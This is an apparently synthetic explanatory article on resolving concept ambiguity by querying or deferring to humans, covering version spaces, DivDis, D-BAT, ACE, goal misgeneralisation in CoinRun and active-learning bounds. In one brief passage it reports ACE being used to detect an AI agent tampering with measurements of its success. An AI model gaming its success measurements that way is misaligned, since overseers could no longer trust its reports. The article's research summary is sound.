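# Resolving Concept Ambiguity by Querying Humans and Deferring to Them

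## When training examples fit several meanings of a concept

Concept ambiguity arises in machine learning when the labelled examples used to teach a concept fit more than one meaning of it. A learner is a program that works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. If two rules agree on every example so far but differ on future cases, studying the same examples more closely will not show which rule the teacher meant. The learner needs more information from the teacher or a way to avoid the cases it cannot judge. Researchers have studied this problem in active learning, where the learner chooses which cases a human labels; selective classification, where it may give no answer; learning to defer, where it leaves some cases to a person; and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

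In a story often used to illustrate this problem, which Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told in 1992, the US army trained an early neural network to recognise tanks half hidden among trees. The network adjusted its numerical weights until its outputs matched the labels on the training photographs. It also correctly sorted the photographs that the researchers had held back as a test, but it failed on a new batch from the same woods. Someone eventually noticed that all the pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and all those without from a cloudy one. The network had learned to recognise shadows. The held-back photographs did not reveal the error because they had the same difference in weather.

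The events probably never took place. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects the retellings, traces none of them to a primary source and finds contradictions on almost every detail. Even careful authors alter the story. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) credits the Dreyfus version but puts the tanks in the cloudy pictures. A year later, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) credited the same version but said the network was distinguishing Soviet tanks from American ones. The urban legend essay's best guess is that the story began with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting after a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, which apparently nobody ever confirmed.

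The essay also argues that the story exaggerates the danger, because programmers now routinely vary the brightness of training images and large image collections come from too many places for one shortcut to work across all of them. This is a fair reply about brightness but a weaker one about backgrounds. In an experiment in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), a network learned to tell cows from birds using photographs in which, about nine times in ten, the cows stood on grass and the birds on water. It reached 97.2% accuracy in training, but only 59.9% on test photographs with the pairing reversed. A network that relied only on the background would have done far worse, so this one had evidently learned something about the animals too, but not enough. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still proposes a remedy for this weakness, and points out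 that many earlier remedies assume some training images that break the pairing.

### The camel example

Suppose a person teaches a learner the word "camel" using only photographs of camels on sand, labelled yes, and cows on grass, labelled no, so that no image separates the animal from its background. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) credits this example to Beery and colleagues (2018) and Arjovsky and colleagues (2019). *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) describes a model that does well on such training data but poorly on cows on sand.

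If the learner considers only the animal and the background, four rules fit everything it has seen. "Camel" may mean the animal (A), the sandy background (B), both together (C) or either one (D). The learner also gives each rule a prior weight, which is its degree of belief in that rule before it asks any questions. The weights below are invented for illustration.

| Interpretation of "camel" | Prior weight | Camel on sand (seen) | Cow on grass (seen) | Camel on grass (unseen) | Cow on sand (unseen) |
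|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the animal | 0.4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| B: the background | 0.3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| C: both together | 0.2 | yes | no | no | no |
| D: either one | 0.1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Total weight for "yes" | | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

These four rules are the only ones that fit the labels. Two animals and two backgrounds make four kinds of photograph, and a rule is a choice of yes or no for each kind, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The labels fix two of the four choices and leave 2² = 4 rules, one for each way of filling in the last two columns. A simple vote among them can't settle the unseen cases, because each case gets two yeses and two noes. In general, if a learner admits every possible rule, the rules that fit its labels split evenly on every case it has not seen. To get any further, it must exclude some rules in advance or prefer some to others.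 Here the weights set the preference, and they leave the camel on grass at exactly even odds.

### The vocabulary

A *candidate interpretation* is a rule for applying the concept that fits all the training examples seen so far, such as A or B. The technical literature calls it a hypothesis. The *version space* is the set of all candidate interpretations, in this case A, B, C and D. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) presented a method that represents the whole set and removes rules that new examples contradict. Mitchell discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

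The *disagreement region* contains the cases on which at least two candidate interpretations give different answers. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which V is the version space, x a case and h(x) the answer of hypothesis h on that case:

DIS(V) = { x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁, h₂ in V }

For the camel learner, the interpretations that fit the training examples disagree only about camels on grass and cows on sand. In every other case they give the same answer, so the learner can answer as confidently as if it had already found the intended meaning.

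That confidence rests on *realizability*, the assumption that the intended interpretation is among the candidates. The survey *Active Learning* (2020) calls a problem realizable when the true function belongs to the set of hypotheses that the learner considers. Suppose the teacher meant only living camels, and the learner is shown a photograph of a bronze camel on sand. The answer is yes under all four interpretations, so the photograph lies outside the disagreement region and the learner gets it wrong with no sign of doubt. In the 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that the assumption ever really holds, since the world is bigger than any set of hypotheses that fits inside a learner. A method that relies on disagreement can therefore miss the ambiguities that nobody thought to represent.

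This ambiguity does no harm while every new photograph shows a camel on sand or a cow on grass. It causes harm under *distribution shift*, when the kinds of cases met in use differ from those seen in training. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists such shifts among the reasons a model that did well in training may act unsafely elsewhere. Sometimes deploying the system causes the shift. Taylor and colleagues imagine an enemy who learns that a tank classifier is in use and starts to disguise its tanks.

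In other cases, a concept works well until the world changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain used to occur together, so a stopped heart was an adequate definition of death. Medicine then made it possible for one to occur without the others, and a police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. This case and the camel on grass are both *novel cases*, meaning that they differ from the examples the learner started with. But almost anyone can tell at a glance whether the animal on the grass is a camel, whereas a patient with a stopped heart and a good chance of recovery was new to humans too, and they had to revise the concept of death before they could apply it.

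### Querying, abstaining and deferring

When a case falls in the disagreement region, the learner can do three things. People easily confuse them because each may look like the machine stopping to consult someone.

To *query* is to ask a human a question and keep the answer as evidence about the concept. The learner shows the person a camel on grass, the person says yes, and the learner rules out B and C. A and D remain, with their weights rescaled from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2. They still differ on the cow on sand, so a second query about it would separate them. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, defines active learning by this ability to query a teacher, and adds that the teacher can also be an experiment or a computer simulation.

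To *abstain* is to give no answer on a case, whatever happens to the case next. The photograph stays unlabelled and the version space doesn't change, so the model will abstain again on the next camel on grass. For a closely related situation, in which cows appeared only on grass in training, *MaskTune* (2022) recommends that the model predict only when cow and grass appear together and abstain otherwise.

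To *defer* is to let a human decide the case instead of the learner. For example, a person looks at the photograph and classifies it as "camel". Unless the learner also keeps that answer as a label, it will have to defer on the next such photograph too.

A learner defers on cases that need a decision now, but it can also query a person about a case that needs no decision. Taylor and colleagues describe a learner that selects, or even synthesises, a picture of an American tank on a sunny day only because the label would rule out some hypotheses. If the person misjudges a deferred photograph, only that photograph ends up in the wrong folder, whereas a wrong answer to a query, if the learner accepts it without question, makes the learner discard the intended interpretation and carry the mistake into later cases.

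A single exchange can serve more than one of these purposes. In KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, the learner outputs a symbol for "ambiguous" and then keeps the label it receives, so it abstains and then queries. The classifier Taylor described in the MIRI talk first flags a picture as ambiguous. Its operators may then intervene on that picture, supply new training data to settle what the old data left open, or both.

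### How the problem got its name

The alignment researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein described this problem for human values in 2014, in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, under the heading "Ambiguity Identification". A training set might label many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of needless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits could well favour anything human-shaped that imitates happiness, and a system that followed it might build large numbers of cheerful animatronic figures. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that finds the dimensions about which its training data give no information and asks its operators about them. They suggested that the queries should resemble the earlier examples but differ along the ambiguous dimension, as a camel on grass does.

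Training data leave nearly everything open. Soares imagined a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. Each question addresses a real gap in the data, so besides detecting gaps, the learner needs some idea of which ones people care about.

Taylor and colleagues used the longer name "inductive ambiguity identification", which they attributed to the 2014 agenda; induction is inferring a general rule from examples. They asked for robust techniques that would identify such ambiguity automatically while "querying the user only when necessary". They wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, because in some settings one small mistake could be catastrophic. In their view, the active learning methods of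 the time mostly fell short because they assumed either a very simple set of hypotheses or future cases drawn from a distribution that the learner could already sample in training. In the same year, Amodei and colleagues wrote about "robustness to distributional change", which Taylor's group considered the same technical challenge.

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry on a website that explained alignment ideas, gives a reason to think this problem is more than active learning with higher stakes. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the tank learner would probably find it first. An ordinary query method might then look for the boundary of that concept by showing the user random pixels at medium levels of brightness. The user would correctly answer "not a tank" each time, and the learner would conclude that tanks require strong sunshine, which only refines the wrong concept.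 The user needed the learner to notice that a second plausible concept fit the same photographs.

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features behind a concept stop occurring together, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the concept to cases where this happens. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, his example is a set of training images in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". Once the system can produce a smiling face with "sad" written on it, it should generate several candidates for what its training rewarded, such as the expression or the text.

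Armstrong does not assume that one candidate is always right. A car in a new colour is still a car, but he counts two direct descendants of the old notion of temperature: the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the feeling of warmth. Someone who had only used the old word could not have said which of the two they meant, and a query would have forced a choice they had never made.

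## Producing the rival interpretations

A learner must already hold more than one possible meaning before it can ask a person which was intended. A camel learner that has settled on the sandy background (B) is unsure only about borderline backgrounds, such as a dry field or a gravel path, so it would never ask about a camel on a lawn. Arbital makes the same objection to ordinary query methods, using tanks instead of camels.

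In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure in a simulation with two features. The correct label depended only on whether the first feature was above zero, but in the training data the second feature rose and fell with the first, so almost all the points lay along a diagonal. Their classifier separated the classes with the straight line that left the widest gap between them. This line was slanted because it depended on both features, and it misclassified points across a large region where the two features conflicted. Much of that region was far from the line, where the classifier was most confident. A standard query method requests labels for the points nearest the line, and the classifier already had most of those right.

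Their remedy uses records of where each image came from, such as the camera or the country. The learner averages its uncertainty over all the images from each source and requests labels for images from the sources with the highest averages. This can select water birds photographed on land even if the classifier is confidently wrong about many of them individually. The remedy requires sources that differ in the relevant way, and Portugal and Spain, for example, may have similar birds in similar places.

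Arbital had suggested the more direct approach of blocking the concept already learned, training again, and seeing whether a substantially different concept also fits. Most of the methods below are versions of this idea.

### Why an ordinary ensemble is not enough

Networks trained from different random starting points, called an ensemble, tend to learn the same thing, so the obvious way to get several interpretations often yields only one. Training adjusts a network according to its remaining errors, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an example the network already classifies well produces hardly any adjustment. Once a network can predict every label from the background, there is almost no pressure to learn about the animal.

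LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that this happens in a small network with one hidden layer. The correct label depended on whether two inputs had opposite signs, so neither input was useful alone. A third input matched the label in nearly every example. The network learned this shortcut first, at an exponential rate, and the shortcut then held back learning of the true rule. Accuracy approached 100% on examples where the shortcut worked and zero where it failed, even with about as much data as the network would have needed to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

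The theorem holds for nearly all random starting points, so training more copies does not help. It covers only extreme correlations, in which exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. For weaker correlations, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut.

### DivDis: heads that must differ

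In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the drain, and it will then do worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, used this example to motivate DivDis, a method that tries to learn both the drain and the disease and then finds out which one the classifier was meant to detect.

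DivDis needs a labelled training set and a second, unlabelled set of cases from the setting where the learner will work. A single network processes each image and passes the result to two or more output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training reduces a weighted sum of three terms:

1. the error of each head on the labelled images;
2. the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled images;
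3. the gap between the share of unlabelled images that each head puts in each class and the share that the designer expects.

Mutual information measures how much the answers of one head reveal about the answers of another:

I(f₁; f₂) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ]

Here a and b are the possible answers of the two heads, and the sum runs over every combination. The sum is zero when the heads are statistically independent. Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement because one head could disagree with another on every unlabelled image by reversing the other's answers, while relying on the same feature. The original answers can be fully predicted from the reversed ones, so their mutual information is high.

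In the camel example, suppose the unlabelled set has equal numbers of the four kinds of photograph. Two heads that both follow the animal share one bit of information. A head for the animal (A) and a head for the background (B) share none, since the animal in a photograph gives no information about its background. Every other pair of interpretations shares at least 0.12 bits. A learner with two heads is therefore pushed towards A and B. This is useful if the teacher meant one of those, but if the teacher meant a camel in a desert (C), the learner will probably have no head for it.

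Once the heads differ, DivDis picks the unlabelled images on which they disagree most, obtains labels for a few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues also describe a way to choose a head without new labels, by showing a person which parts of a training image each head relies on.

They tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and water birds, after removing every training image that showed a land bird against water or a water bird against land. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, against 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Giving the ensemble the same selection step raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, because both of its networks had learned to classify by the background.

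With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two methods that used 128 such labels for further training. In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and in training the digit always matched the vehicle. When the digit no longer matched, the existing methods did no better than chance at recognising the vehicle, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. One label was enough to find the better head.

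DivDis has a smaller advantage where the training data already contain some exceptions. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A method that gives extra weight to misclassified examples reached 81.1%, but it needed group labels to tune its settings and fell to 40.6% without them.

### D-BAT and the choice of unlabelled data

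D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced at about the same time, is closer to Arbital's suggestion because it trains its networks one after another. The first learns in the usual way. The second must fit the same labels while contradicting the first on the unlabelled cases, where it pays this penalty:

−log [ p₁(yes) p₂(no) + p₁(no) p₂(yes) ]

If both networks give a camel on grass a 90% chance of being a "camel", the expression in brackets is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network lowers its estimate to 10%, the penalty drops to 0.20.

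When each handwritten digit had its own colour in training, ordinary training scored 12.3% on digits with random colours, and D-BAT scored 90.2%. On images that joined digits to vehicles, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% when the unlabelled images came from the same distribution as the test images. Its accuracy was only 58.0% when Pagliardini and colleagues instead used unlabelled images containing frogs, cats and other things but no cars or trucks. They also warn of a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second network can give the same answers as the first on the training images and the opposite answers on the unlabelled ones, without learning any new feature.

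The two methods also suit different mixtures of unlabelled cases. If the unlabelled photographs show only camels on grass and cows on sand, A and B give opposite answers to all of them, which D-BAT rewards. DivDis would penalise the same pair heavily, because each answer can be predicted from the other. With all four kinds in equal numbers, A and B suit DivDis perfectly, but D-BAT also penalises them for agreeing about camels on sand, where both interpretations correctly give "yes".

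Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved this pattern for a simple two-dimensional problem and found it again in images of digits and vehicles. D-BAT worked best when the shortcut and the true rule disagreed on every unlabelled case, and DivDis when they disagreed on half. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy on other mixtures. A designer will usually not know which mixture the unlabelled cases contain.

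### ACE: disagreement on selected cases

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) use "mix rate" to mean the share of unlabelled cases on which the candidate interpretations differ. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), needs only a minimum value for this rate.

With two heads, ACE multiplies the first head's probability of "yes" by the second head's probability of "no" for each image in an unlabelled batch. It selects the images with the highest products and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. It then does the same with the answers swapped, and leaves the rest of the batch unused. This training turns slight initial differences between the heads into distinct rules. If the designer sets a minimum mix rate of 10% and divides it equally between the two directions, a batch of 64 images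 supplies three images for each. The minimum starts at zero and rises during training, so that the heads first separate on the clearest cases.

Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible loss under ACE as long as the assumed minimum mix rate is no higher than the true rate. This holds for D-BAT only at a mix rate of 100%, and for DivDis only at one rate, which is 50% when each concept applies to half the cases. Other pairs may also achieve the lowest loss, so training may still settle on one of them.

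In tests on six image and text datasets with mix rates from 10% to 100%, ACE did best overall when its assumed minimum mix rate was correct and fairly close to the true rate. A version that assumed at least 50% performed poorly when the true rate was lower. On the original Waterbirds, whose training set includes some birds on the wrong background, the 50% version had a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, against 67.7% for DivDis, 51.1% for ordinary training and 33.1% for D-BAT. The lead over DivDis is well within the variation between runs. ACE was clearly better than DivDis at classifying the background, with 90.7% accuracy against 72.9%. This matters for querying users, because a head that relies partly on the bird and partly on the background will pick unclear examples to show them.

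The version with a 10% minimum reached only 53.9% in the same worst-group test, so the designer's guess makes a large difference. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse. This worked reasonably well, but they used the true answers to decide what counted as noticeable.

They also applied ACE to two small language models that had to tell real successes from cases where an AI agent had tampered with the measurements of success. On one benchmark ACE came within a point of the best detector, and on the other it beat the simpler baselines. The best detector learned from cases where the measurements contradicted one another. ACE did not use those measurements, so it might still work when an agent's tampering leaves no contradictions.

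### From classifiers to goals

Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and several co-authors developed ACE, also recreated the tank story. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of empty forests on dark days, and trained an image classifier, which learned to detect brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabelled pictures without this bias to produce a second hypothesis. They could show a person the difference with just the two pictures on which the hypotheses disagreed most, one that only the first classified as a tank and one that only the second did. An algorithm with only the brightness hypothesis could not have picked out these pictures, because it would have had no second hypothesis to compare.

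In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on an agent that plays a simple video game of the same name. The agent earns a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. The researchers then tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The standard agent kept its skills in the new setting but pursued the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it.

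The ACE agent explored 50 of the altered levels without receiving any reward. From the images it collected there and its earlier record of rewards, the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to match reaching the right and getting the coin. The agent could pursue the average of the two, or it could show a person two pictures, one that scored highly under each function, and ask which was correct, a question answered with a single bit. The agent then trained a little more in the altered levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

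| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

Moving right at random already collects the coin more than half the time, so it is fairer to compare the agents by their gains over that baseline. The standard agent beat it by 3.63 points and the ACE agent with feedback beat it by 16.20. Some of the difference might come from the ACE agent's extra practice in the altered levels, which the standard agent did not get. But that practice was tiny compared with the ACE agent's original training, and the ACE agent visibly turned back for coins it had passed.

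The experiment supports a much narrower claim than the paper's title, which refers to "solving" goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong and colleagues described ACE as proprietary and did not explain how it produced the two reward functions, so other researchers could not check that step from the paper. There were only two candidates, one of which was right, and anyone could recognise the coin. One bit of human feedback cannot decide among three or more candidates, and a person who did not know which outcome was better could not have supplied that bit.

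*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains the agent in levels that separate the two goals. This removes the need for rival hypotheses but requires a reliable reward in those levels, which ACE did not need. Both methods need access to situations where the goals call for different behavior, so neither can work if every coin available before deployment is on the right.

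### When the intended interpretation is missing

None of these methods guarantees that the intended interpretation is among those it produces, and Benoit and colleagues proved that diversity alone cannot ensure it. For any n unseen cases with yes-or-no answers, there are 2n − 1 rules that all fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half of the unseen cases, and do no better than chance at the intended labels. The camel example has two unseen kinds of photograph, so the formula gives three rules. If the teacher meant the animal (A), these rules are B, C and D, and each gets at most one of the two new kinds right.

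In practice, these methods depend on the network's tendency to learn some features more readily than others. The same tendency caused the trouble with ordinary ensembles, and it is hard to control. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best combination of network design and pretraining with the second best lowered scores by up to 20 points, and that the best combination differed between datasets. The best choice also depended on the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using a more elaborate one, while with another set the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%.

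Adding heads did not help. On Waterbirds, D-BAT with its second-best network design scored 57.1% with both two networks and five, so the extra networks did not narrow the gap to the best design. DivDis got worse when the researchers tried as many as 64 heads. In all these tests, they assumed a perfect choice among the heads, so better questions would not have raised the scores.

Different interpretations are harder to produce on larger problems. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained sets of five classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On slightly corrupted images, five ordinary classifiers gave an average of 1.09 different answers per image, and both DivDis and D-BAT gave 1.04. Their own method encourages disagreement on difficult training images, so it needs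 no separate unlabelled set, and it raised the average to 5.00, the maximum. They also tested accuracy on drawings and other unusual renderings of familiar objects. Averaging the diverse classifiers improved accuracy, but the best single one scored 45.3%, against 45.4% for the best of five ordinary classifiers with varied training settings, so the extra disagreement did not supply a better interpretation for a learner that has to pick one.

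The penalties that encourage disagreement can also fail to maximise it. The number of cases on which two models differ changes in jumps, so training has to use a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two such substitutes can fail when there are more than two classes. Even with unlimited data, a model that minimises the substitute perfectly may not reach the greatest possible difference between its disagreement on new data and on old data. Both substitutes come from work on estimating errors and detecting harmful shifts. About D-BAT's penalty, Marchant and colleagues say only that it has no formal guarantee. Their negative result does not apply to a yes-or-no concept like "camel".

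Rival interpretations are even harder to produce for language. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* extended its methods for finding diverse features to language modelling and found the task too difficult for the methods' assumptions. A commenter on Arbital's entry doubted that such methods are necessary, since a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two proposed classifications of a new image. On this view, the difficulty is getting the system to care about the ambiguity. Another commenter replied that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what one wants, cannot assume it has already solved that problem.

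A single query may not reveal that the intended interpretation is missing. Suppose the heads have learned B, C and D, and the teacher, who meant A, confirms that a camel on grass is a camel. Only D gave that answer, so D now has a perfect score. D would get a second query, about a cow on sand, wrong, and then no head would fit both answers. The learner could take this as evidence that it needs new candidates, but DivDis as Lee and colleagues describe it returns the head with the highest score.

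## Choosing which case to ask about

A learner with several interpretations has to decide which case to show the person, and choosing well can cut the number of answers it needs from a thousand to ten. We assume for now that the person always answers correctly. Only cases in the disagreement region are worth asking about. For the camel learner, these are camels on grass and cows on sand.

### Splitting the weight

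Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, needs the least calculation. For each new case, the learner picks two interpretations at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and asks the person only if the two imply different answers. If the interpretations that imply "yes" have a combined weight of p, the learner asks with probability 2p(1 − p).

Generalized binary search compares all the available cases and picks the one that divides the weight most evenly. A "yes" has probability p and removes 1 − p of the weight, while a "no" has probability 1 − p and removes p. The expected weight removed is again 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

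The third rule, expected information gain, measures the learner's uncertainty by its entropy, H = −Σ w log₂ w, where the sum runs over the weights. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and the camel learner starts with 1.85 bits. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wrote the gain from asking about a case x in two equivalent ways:

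gain(x) = H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | y, x, D]

gain(x) = H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

Here θ is the interpretation, D the labels so far, y the person's answer, and E an average over the possible answers or interpretations. To use the first formula, the learner must recalculate its beliefs for every possible answer to every possible question. It can compute the second from the predictions it already has. Houlsby and colleagues called their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it favours cases where each interpretation gives a high probability to one answer, but the interpretations differ on which answer that is.

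| Photograph | Weight for "yes" | Expected weight removed | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel on grass | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| Cow on sand | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.97 bits |
| Camel on sand | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner asks about the camel on grass. Either answer leaves two interpretations, and a question about the cow on sand then separates them. For yes-or-no questions with correct answers, the three rules rank cases in the same order, because each score depends only on how even the split is.

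They differ from asking about whatever the learner finds hardest to predict. Suppose fog hides both the animal and the background, and every interpretation gives a 50% chance of "yes". The answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the first term of the second formula is one bit. The second term is also one bit, so the gain is zero.

Choosing questions by information gain also partly answers Arbital's objection that a tank learner would waste its questions on medium levels of brightness. Suppose the learner gives a weight of 0.9 to brightness, spread evenly over many possible cut-offs, and 0.1 to the presence of a tank. Asking about an empty scene of medium brightness splits the cut-offs in half and has an expected yield of 0.99 bits, compared with 0.47 for a tank on a dull day, so the learner starts with brightness. But each answer of "not a tank" eliminates half the remaining cut-offs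 and not the tank interpretation, whose weight rises from 0.10 to 0.18, 0.31 and then 0.47. The learner therefore asks three questions about the wrong concept before it asks about the tank on a dull day, provided that the right concept was among its candidates.

### When choosing saves labels

The camel learner needs both answers, in either order, so a clever rule for choosing questions helps it only by avoiding the useless ones. In larger problems, how much such a rule helps varies greatly.

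Suppose a learner has photographs of 1,000 camels ordered by age and wants to know which ones the teacher calls calves. The cut-off could fall in any of 1,001 places. Asking about the middle camel eliminates about half of these places, the next question eliminates about half of the rest, and ten questions are enough to find the cut-off. In general, finding a threshold on n ordered cases takes about log₂ n queries. Dasgupta points out in the survey *Two faces of active learning* that a million cases take 20.

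Now suppose the word is the name of one particular camel. Each of the 1,000 interpretations accepts a different photograph, so a "no" eliminates only one. The learner needs about 500 questions on average and 999 at worst. Like the learner studying calves, it began with about ten bits of uncertainty, but its first question yields 0.011 bits instead of one. No selection rule can fix this, because every available question is equally uninformative.

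Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, found the same difficulty in an ordinary kind of concept, where a straight line separates "yes" from "no". If the cases are n points on a circle, the line can cut off any single point. Some of these concepts therefore require a label for every point, although the average over all of them is only about log n labels. Other families of concepts require many labels even on average. If the interpretations are all the ways of accepting exactly d of n cases, where d is at least two and at most half of n, every strategy needs an average of at least n/8 labels.

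An even split doesn't guarantee fewer questions either. If a learner considers every possible rule for 20 unseen kinds of photograph, it starts with 2²⁰ interpretations, about a million. Each question splits the remaining interpretations in half, so the learner needs 20 answers to get down to one, which means asking about every kind.

A greedy learner picks the best next question without planning ahead. Dasgupta proved that if the best possible plan needs Q questions on average, and w is the smallest weight of any interpretation, the greedy rule needs at most 4Q ln(1/w). Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, cite a tighter limit of Q(ln(1/w) + 1). With a million equally weighted interpretations, the tighter limit is almost 15Q. Golovin and colleagues also point out that, for n interpretations, even approximating the best plan to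 within a factor that grows more slowly than log n is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast algorithm to guarantee much better.

The greedy rule can do badly because it ignores how one answer changes the value of later questions. Dasgupta constructed a set of 2n + 1 interpretations for which the best plan averages fewer than three questions and the greedy rule averages at least n/2. The example depends on extremely unequal weights, from 1/2 down to 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. With equal weights, the greedy rule's worst-case performance is much closer to that of the best plan.

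### The disagreement coefficient

A learner can also do without any ranking. In a method by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, unlabelled cases arrive one at a time, and the learner asks about a case whenever its remaining interpretations disagree. Otherwise it infers the label. The number of questions then depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks, which Hanneke's *disagreement coefficient* measures:

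θ = sup over r > 0 of P[DIS(B(h\*, r))] / r

In this formula θ is the coefficient, whereas in BALD it is an interpretation. The intended interpretation is h\*, and B(h\*, r) is the set of all interpretations that differ from h\* on at most a share r of cases. DIS is the disagreement region of that set, P is the probability that a new case falls in that region, and "sup" means the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches.

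For calves, the coefficient is 2. If every remaining cut-off differs from the right one on at most 1% of camels, the doubtful camels all lie within 1% on either side of the right cut-off, so they make up at most 2% of the total. For the name of one camel among 1,000, the coefficient is 500. Any two interpretations differ on just two photographs, or 0.2% of the total, but every photograph is one on which some interpretations disagree. The learner can therefore infer hardly anything, even though each interpretation is almost right.

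Dasgupta gives the number of labels the active learner needs as roughly θ d log(1/ε), leaving out smaller factors. Here ε is the tolerated error rate, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of interpretations is. A learner that labels random cases needs about d/ε labels. Reducing the tolerated error from 1% to 0.1% therefore multiplies that learner's labels by ten but raises the active learner's bound by only 50%, although a large θ cancels this advantage.

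Rare concepts often have large coefficients. If one camel in 1,000 falls within the age range for "adolescent camel", the coefficient is at least 1,000, because the learner may have to search the whole herd before it finds an example. Once it has found the range, the learner behaves as if the coefficient were 4. A teacher can eliminate most of the search by supplying one adolescent camel at the start.

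Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, proved that slow growth in the disagreement coefficient is equivalent to large savings in labels for this kind of learner, even if no interpretation is perfect. Slow growth is also equivalent to a rapid fall in the share of cases on which a cautious classifier must abstain, since the learner and the classifier both treat a case as settled only when all the plausible interpretations agree on it.

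Active learning may start to save labels only late in training. In one of Dasgupta's experiments, the best classifier had an error of 5%, and active learning gave no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%. Its advantage then grew quickly, and with 50 labels it reached an accuracy that took ordinary learning about 500. The test was optimistic because the learner used information about the best classifier that it would not have in practice.

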